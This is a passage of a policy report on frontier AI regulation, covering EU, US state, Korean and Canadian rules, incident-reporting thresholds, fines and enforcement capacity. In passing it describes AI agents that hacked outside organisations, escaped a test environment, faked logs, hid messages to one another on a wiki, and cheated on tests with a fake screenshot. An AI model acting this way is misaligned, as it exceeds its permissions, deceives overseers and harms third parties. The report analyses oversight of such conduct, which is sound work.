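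The second argument depends on the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market, the exclusion for work before release would not apply, and OpenAI would have had to report any serious incident the model helped to cause. This argument seems stronger, but it would not cover an incident involving only unreleased models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

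A developer's newest models are often its most capable, and it may test them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. OpenAI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do. An incident duty that starts at release therefore doesn't cover the period before release, when a serious incident may be especially likely. The American state laws do cover it, because they apply to frontier models whether or not the developer has released them.

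### What Brussels knew and when

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public found out (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). In Anthropic's incidents, Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The officials expected more information from both developers and had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

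But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, said of the OpenAI incident, "We learned of it from a corporate blog," according to The Next Web. Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI could have briefed the Commission privately without anyone telling members of the Parliament. The officials' remarks don't make clear whether the Commission heard days or only hours before the public, so they don't establish whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline, if it applied.

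A private briefing may not count as a formal report. The Commission can compare a formal report with its template and the deadlines, while a company can largely choose what to say in a briefing. The AI Office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises it. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers still dispute whether the act applies to the incidents.

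OpenAI did file a formal report about another incident. In the spring, its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki, where they wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September, but Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The Commission later said that it had received an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The Next Web notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the code's deadlines, if any, applied.

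OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv asked the Commission about it in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

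### How easily an incident should trigger a report

Supporters of a high threshold worry mainly that a lower one would produce too many irrelevant reports. An emergency office spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to force developers to report "every cybersecurity incident". A successful phishing attack on a developer's staff or a theft of customer records may reveal nothing about the dangers of the developer's models.

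Models also often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena report that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. If developers had to report every such attempt, officials could receive thousands of reports and miss the few that mattered. Writing reports could also take staff away from containing a serious incident in its first hours.

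Critics of the current threshold reply that it requires developers to know too much before they report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the duty to report shouldn't depend on having the information needed to judge an incident, because a report is supposed to produce that information. The faked logs, for example, are among the best evidence that OpenAI's agents were deceptive, but they became public only after outside researchers studied the agents' records, in an inquiry that no law required. A developer that investigates less thoroughly may never find such evidence, and so may never "discover" an incident that it has to report.

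If a reporting duty applies only after deaths or huge losses, officials would almost certainly hear about the disaster without a report, and by then they could no longer prevent it.

Arnold and Llerena would keep loss of control and deception as grounds for reporting but would not require either for an incident to be reportable. They would also have developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. To address the worry about noise, they would match the report to the event. A short notice takes a company little effort, so the law could require one for a wide range of incidents and reserve detailed reports for the most serious. In an emergency, a developer could send a brief notice first and a full account later. It could combine less urgent incidents in a periodic report, with some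 details anonymised. Regulators could adjust the categories as they learned which reports were useful.

This is a good answer for the states' four-item reports, which are short and would come from only a few companies. It works less well for the proposed categories, because "unexpected" is nearly as open to argument as "deceptive". A developer that had seen many escapes could say another one was expected.

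A trigger based on an observable event would avoid much of this argument. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model gained access to another organisation's systems without permission. The Hugging Face breach and the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta would qualify, while the fake screenshot would not. Nobody would have to establish what the model intended or how much the risk of catastrophe had increased. The rule would miss a model that escaped its test environment but stayed inside the developer's network, so the law would need a separate trigger for containment failures. New York's original definition included something close to such a trigger. OpenAI, which opposed California's earlier, stricter bill, has called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach.

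Even a better trigger wouldn't help if the developer didn't notice the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what the agents had done to the German wiki. Members of the public can submit reports through Cal OES's portal, but under the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, the only reports the office must review are those from developers.

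## Penalties, regulators and the enforcement record

A developer that hides an incident or breaks its own safety framework pays no fine unless an official finds out, proves the breach and decides to penalise it. Whether a duty deters a company therefore depends as much on who monitors compliance as on the size of the fine.

### Maximum fines

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, while the American states and South Korea use fixed caps. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3% at more than €9 billion.

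California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The table applies these caps to a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for this developer | Time it takes to earn that much |
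|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $600 million | 11 days |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | The same | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The same | 26 minutes |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,400 | 32 seconds |

The American totals could be higher because the caps apply to each violation. A company that ignored part of its framework every day for a month might have committed one violation or 30, and SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

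### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that someone deciding whether to break a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment.

Suppose the developer in the table has promised in its framework to give outside testers three weeks with each new model. A rival is about to release a model, and the developer expects to earn an extra $50 million if it skips the tests and releases first. It thinks it has a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine. Its expected penalties are:

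- EU: 0.1 × $600 million = $60 million
- California: 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000

By skipping the tests, the developer would expect to lose $10 million under EU law but gain $49.9 million under California law. Better detection wouldn't make skipping them unprofitable in California, because even if the developer were sure to be fined $1 million, it would still be $49 million ahead. The state would have to prove at least 50 separate violations to cancel the gain.

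The EU figure is probably too high. The Commission must set a fine in proportion to the gravity and duration of the breach, so it would rarely impose the maximum. If the fine were 1% of turnover, or $200 million, the developer's expected penalty would fall to $20 million, and skipping the tests would cost less than running them. The chance of a fine would have to exceed 25% to deter the developer.

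The fine can also be compared with the harm a breach might cause to other people. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion. If skipping the tests raised the chance of a disaster costing that much by one in 10,000, the expected damage would be $100,000, the same as California's expected penalty. At one in 1,000, it would be ten times the penalty. California's cap is therefore too low for the most dangerous breaches, unless officials catch nearly all of them or courts count each breach as several violations.

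Companies also care about costs that this arithmetic leaves out. A lawsuit by the state could reveal embarrassing documents, put off business customers or frighten investors just before a share sale. These costs may well exceed $1 million, and they probably do more than the fine to make large developers comply with SB 53. But like the fine, they depend on somebody discovering the breach.

### Taking a model off the market

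The EU's strongest sanction is the Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised this possibility on 11 September 2026 when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

If the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of that in the EU, its EU revenue would be about $77 million a week. Losing access to that market for eight weeks would cost it about $615 million, slightly more than the maximum fine. The loss would also begin immediately, whereas a company can contest a fine for years.

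The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases if the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. The Commission may not have to open a formal case first. The grounds include an imminent risk of serious harm to health, and the measures can keep a new model off the market.

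Using this power would also hurt the EU. European companies and public bodies that had built products on the model would lose it, and a ban on an American model would anger the US government. McNeil (2026) notes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have already irritated President Trump. Developers know this, so they may reasonably consider a ban much less likely than a fine. The threat of a ban is most credible for a model that nobody in Europe uses yet.

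SB 53 gives California no comparable power, though South Korean and Chinese officials can also take some services offline.

### How many people enforce the rules

When the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Published figures for the office vary because they cover different groups of staff:

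- The whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, in a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
- The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027.
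- McNeil reports an expansion of 38 people, which may be the same recruitment.

If the Commission fills all 40 posts, the two units will have about 111 people, short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for 2030.

The Code of Practice's drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties, so a unit of 36 people has between two and seven for each company. METR's study at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered mainly one subject. The AI Office could therefore probably investigate one or two developers thoroughly, but not all of them at once.

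Pay makes it hard for the EU AI Office to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The office has since filled a long-vacant post by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts.

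Reports from outsiders can help the office find more problems using few extra resources. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a complaint tool for the public, a secure tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The last may be especially useful because these companies test the models they depend on and can notice when a developer's documentation is wrong.

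New York is starting with a much smaller staff. Its new oversight office, DIGIT, got its first full-time employee in September 2026, less than four months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The employee, Marc Gilman, is a lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations of the act and other AI safety laws. The unit had a leader but was still hiring.

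One advantage in New York is that large developers must pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, according to EconoTimes. DIGIT can also impose penalties for certain violations of the disclosure and payment rules without waiting for the attorney general to sue.

California did not create a dedicated regulator. Developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles fires, floods and earthquakes and has no power to sue. The attorney general's office can sue, but it has many other laws to enforce.

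### The first requests from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The date is consistent with an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

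Some later reports give other dates because they describe later events. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) starts from 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing. October reports mostly cover questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations.

The August requests covered two subjects. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, including:

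- how they protect their models, both physically and against hackers, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The headline figure of 30 refers to these copyright requests, so it is a poor guide to how many developers had to answer questions about severe risks. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but she said the safety questions had not gone to every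 developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine if it fails to respond. A misleading answer can lead to a fine even if it is given in response to the first letter.

This caution is deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when talks are not enough. Talks may get information faster than a legal dispute would, but they leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is making progress or being stalled.

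### From questions to a formal case

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or formal case against a developer under the rules for general-purpose models. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their incidents, including how many had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

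Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission might get around the act's research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal work. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

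After opening a case, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can examine the evidence. The Commission can close the case, accept binding promises or impose a fine. It has five years to act, and it can reopen a closed case if the company gave misleading information or broke its promises.

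Four months without a fine isn't a sign of failure by EU standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission fined no platform in the first year. It opened a case against X in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect, and fined X €120 million two years later. At the same pace, a case opened this winter would end in late 2028. By then the developer would have replaced the model several times and long since secured any advantage it had gained from the breach.

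Critics want the Commission to move faster. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge it to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. This may be the more useful demand, because officials who can't verify an answer will struggle to prove it was misleading.

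### California's record

California's law has been in force longer but has produced even less visible enforcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but the state has announced no penalty under SB 53. State emergency officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, so a case based on the missing report looks weak. Bonta could still ask whether OpenAI followed its published framework or misled the public about its safeguards, which SB 53 also covers.

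In August, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Her remark isn't evidence that companies are breaking the law. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, and some have, but legislators can't see whether staff follow it. Bauer-Kahan also told the hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed, according to Mission Local. If the emergency office received no reports, it could therefore mean that companies were behaving well, that they were hiding incidents, or that the law's definition of an incident was too narrow.

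New York's act is not yet in force, and South Korea is deferring most fines. Nobody has measured compliance with any frontier AI law. The closest evidence comes from a city law on hiring software and from voluntary pledges.

### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city can fine them up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

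For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. It requires an audit only for tools that largely replace or heavily influence a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

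The New York State Comptroller's office came closer to measuring the actual violation rate in December 2025, when it audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

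If all 17 cases were real, the department caught about 6% of them. At that rate, the developer with $20 billion in revenue would face an expected penalty of about $35 million in the EU and $59,000 in California, even with maximum fines.

Frontier regulators should do better than 6% on the duties that companies perform in public, because they supervise a few famous companies instead of thousands of employers, and researchers and journalists read every framework those companies publish. The hiring law is a closer guide to duties performed in private. A developer decides whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, just as an employer decides whether its software counts as a covered tool, and people outside the company rarely know enough to complain.

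### Scores on the White House pledges

The second study covers many of the relevant companies but no binding law. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures.

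OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

A company scored zero if it had published nothing the researchers could credit, so it may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The average also includes several firms that don't build frontier models. A company can score high by describing a safeguard well even if it applies it badly. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment the year after the company ranked first.

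The pledges carried no fines, yet OpenAI scored far higher than the hiring law's results would suggest. The two studies measured different things, so the gap proves little about fines, but it fits the idea that large, closely watched companies will publish a good deal without a legal threat, particularly when publishing makes them look responsible. The pledges produced the least on security, where the law now requires more. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the AI Office raised the same subject in its first letters. Researchers could test whether the law has made companies disclose more than they did voluntarily by applying the 2025 scoring scheme to the new frameworks.

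## How duties are delayed, narrowed and repealed

A duty can pass all six parts of the test and still be delayed, weakened or dropped before anyone enforces it. A president can revoke it, or a legislature can postpone it. Its sponsor may have to weaken it to get a governor's signature. Congress can override a state's law, and a national bill can lapse if an election comes before it passes.

### Repeal: the American order of 2023

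Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, created the first federal reporting duty for frontier developers. The text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The department was to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report:

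- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of adversarial tests, which at first included any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to disclose where these were and how powerful they were.

Wilfully withholding information that officials demand under the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. But Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department's existing rules bound a company only after it received a survey. The department therefore proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made quarterly reports automatic. The reports would have covered plans for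 the following six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The main requirement lost was advance notice. None of the three state frontier laws requires a developer to tell officials that it is about to train a model, or where its computing clusters are. The threshold of 10^26 operations survived, and all three states use it.

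The White House did not replace the order with anything similar for more than 16 months. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary review will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

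In September, six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

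The government has also used pressure that appears in neither document. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. Developers may therefore face more federal pressure now than they did under Biden, but with fewer written rules. A later president could drop this approach without revoking anything.

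### Postponement: the EU's high-risk duties

Legislators can delay a statute's duties by changing its dates, even though a statute is harder to remove than an executive order. The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force as Regulation 2026/1744 on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start six days later, but will now start 16 months late, in December 2027. The duties for regulated products will start 12 months late, in August 2028.

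Netlaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* reports that the main reason given for the delay was that companies were still waiting for harmonised technical standards to explain how to comply. European standards bodies had been due to deliver these in 2025. The Commission first proposed starting the duties once standards and guidance were ready, with the new dates as a final limit. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies more certainty, but the duties could still begin before the standards are finished.

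Missing standards are a reasonable excuse for a software firm that has to test a hiring tool for bias without knowing which method officials will accept. But developers of general-purpose models had to comply before any European standard existed, with only the Code of Practice as a guide. Legislators could have handled the high-risk duties the same way, starting them on time with interim guidance and delaying the fines.

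Civil liberties groups attacked the delay as part of a wider rollback of digital rights. The act's transitional rules strengthen their case, because the delay will permanently exempt some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. A firm that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. The delay also favours firms that waited over firms that had already paid to be ready for August 2026.

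The regulation did not change the duties on general-purpose models, so frontier developers got no extra time to meet them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation neither suspends nor defers these duties, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, finds that it rolled back nothing already in force.

### Narrowing: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Mission Local reports that SB 1047 would have made developers assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, pay for annual outside audits and maintain a "kill switch".

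| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned only if the developer's own framework says so |
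| Shutdown capability | Required before training starts | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, for breaches that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's maximum penalty for a model trained with $200 million of computing power would have been $20 million for a first serious breach and $60 million for a later one.

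In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public false confidence because it targeted the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on better evidence. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged him to intervene, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

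Newsom's objection about model size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53. That law uses the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed and adds a revenue test for its main duties, so it does even less about small, dangerous models. His objection to strict standards fits SB 53 better, since the law lets developers write their own. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 too.

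After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Wiener told Mission Local that the critics who had called the risks science fiction were wrong. He also said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

Wiener is probably right about reporting. Like New York's original bill, SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the breach did not.

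It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. The first annual audit might not have been finished by July. A shutdown capability helps only if the developer knows something has gone wrong, and OpenAI realised too late.

### Displacement: federal preemption of state laws

Congress can override state laws by statute. A president can't do so by order, and an agency can do so only with powers Congress has given it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

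The White House then tried other methods. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three:

- The December 2025 executive order that threatened some of the states' broadband funding also created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
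- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act.

EPIC, a privacy group that opposes all three, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. By late November, none of the three had led to a court ruling that settled the question.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, but no court had ruled yet. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but it had already postponed the act in 2025, before the president's order. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the commission's July proposal still named the repealed act.

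In Congress, proposals to override state law have become narrower. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act, the version introduced in July, barred "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But those areas include most of what the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws require.

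In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. By 4 December, none of the three main frontier bills would have preempted stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

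State laws are therefore safer than they were a year ago, but not secure. Democrats take control of the House in January, but Trump, who wants a single, light national standard, can still veto bills. Even a federal minimum would lead to disputes over whether a state's law is stronger than the federal one. For example, a state might require an audit that federal law doesn't, but give developers longer to report an incident. A court would then have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause.

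### Lapse: Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law, though it was never voted down. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks, monitor their safeguards, and tell a minister if a system caused or was likely to cause serious harm. The maximum fine for breaking these duties would have been C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

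The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so it was unclear whom it would bind. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed the covered uses and added duties for general-purpose systems, but these gave the parliamentary committee more to examine. The committee had not finished on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had parliament prorogued. The bill died because unfinished government bills lapse when a session ends. An election followed in April, and the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

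Combining AI and privacy in one bill probably lengthened the delay, since a dispute about either part could hold up both. The government also spent two and a half years on a bill that had limited time to pass, because a Canadian parliament can last five years at most and a minority government often falls sooner.

### Whether cheap duties last longer

If companies fight hardest against the duties that cost them most, disclosure duties should last longer than requirements for audits and technical controls. The table sorts the duties by what they require and whether they already applied when someone tried to change them.

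| Duty | What it demands | Already in force? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal reporting | Disclosure to officials | Yes | Revoked |
| EU marking of AI output | Disclosure | No | Four extra months, for existing systems only |
| California safety frameworks | Mostly disclosure | No | Kept when SB 53 replaced SB 1047 |
| EU duties on the most capable models | Testing and risk reduction | Yes | Kept |
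| EU high-risk duties | Testing, oversight and records | No | Postponed by 12 or 16 months |
| SB 1047's audits and shutdown capability | Outside checks and technical controls | No | Vetoed |
| Colorado's duty of care | Preventing discrimination | No | Replaced by a law based on notice |
| Canada's high-impact duties | Risk assessment and reduction | No | Lapsed |

Two of the three disclosure duties survived largely intact, compared with one of the five costlier duties. This fits the theory, but eight cases chosen partly because something happened to them can't establish a rate. Canada's bill is also poor evidence about cost, because its privacy provisions also lapsed when the session ended.

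The two exceptions suggest that a duty's survival depends on more than its cost. The federal reporting duty cost little for companies that already kept the information, yet it lasted less than 15 months because it rested on an executive order that the next president could revoke. The EU's duties on the most capable models are among the most demanding in any AI law, and they survived. They were in a statute, had already applied for nearly a year, and covered only a few companies, most of which had signed a code promising to follow them. Far more firms faced the EU's high-risk duties, and they could truthfully say that they didn't yet know how to comply.

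The surviving duties are all in statutes, and most resemble what large developers were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks, which the leading companies had written before any law required them. But even disclosure duties can shrink, as New York's did when the state narrowed its definition of an incident.

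Illinois's annual audit requirement will be a good test of whether a costlier duty can last. It is in a statute but doesn't start until 2028, which gives opponents a year to seek a delay or a weaker version. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, and this could help protect the requirement. If developers are already paying for outside audits by 2028, the Illinois duty will add little to their costs, so they will have less reason to fight it.

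## Whether the duties limit what frontier developers do

Most surviving duties resemble what large developers were already doing, so a company might meet them all without changing its plans. The decisions that matter most to those plans are starting a training run, using the model inside the company, releasing it, and withdrawing it.

### Which decisions the law reaches

No AI law in force lets an official stop a training run before it begins. The EU comes closest to requiring advance notice. Article 52 of its AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations. The developer may know this before training ends. California's SB 53 requires no such notice.

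Internal use is only slightly more constrained. Large developers in California must send the state summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments they make of it, but officials can't forbid the use on the basis of those summaries. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only when it has assessed a risk, and no law sets a minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to assess less. The EU's Code of Practice also covers internal use, but the act's research exemption makes it doubtful that the Commission could order a company to stop using a model it has never put on the market.

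Officials have much more power over release and withdrawal. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market or order its withdrawal, and Chinese regulators can do the same with public chatbots. The American state laws require only a report on or before the day of release.

In the table, "information only" means officials can demand reports about a decision but can't forbid or reverse it. The last column covers a law that Congress did not write with AI safety in mind.

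| Decision | EU AI Act | China's generative AI rules | California SB 53 | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Information only | No reach | No reach | Can deny chips to foreign developers |
| Using a model internally | Information only, with disputed reach before release | No reach | Information only | Can bar foreign staff |
| Releasing a model | Can forbid | Can forbid, for public services | Information only | Can restrict, on a disputed legal basis |
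| Withdrawing a model | Can order | Can order | No reach | Forced a withdrawal in June 2026, on a disputed legal basis |

A developer's own framework can make the California column stricter, but only until the developer amends it.

### The order that took two models offline

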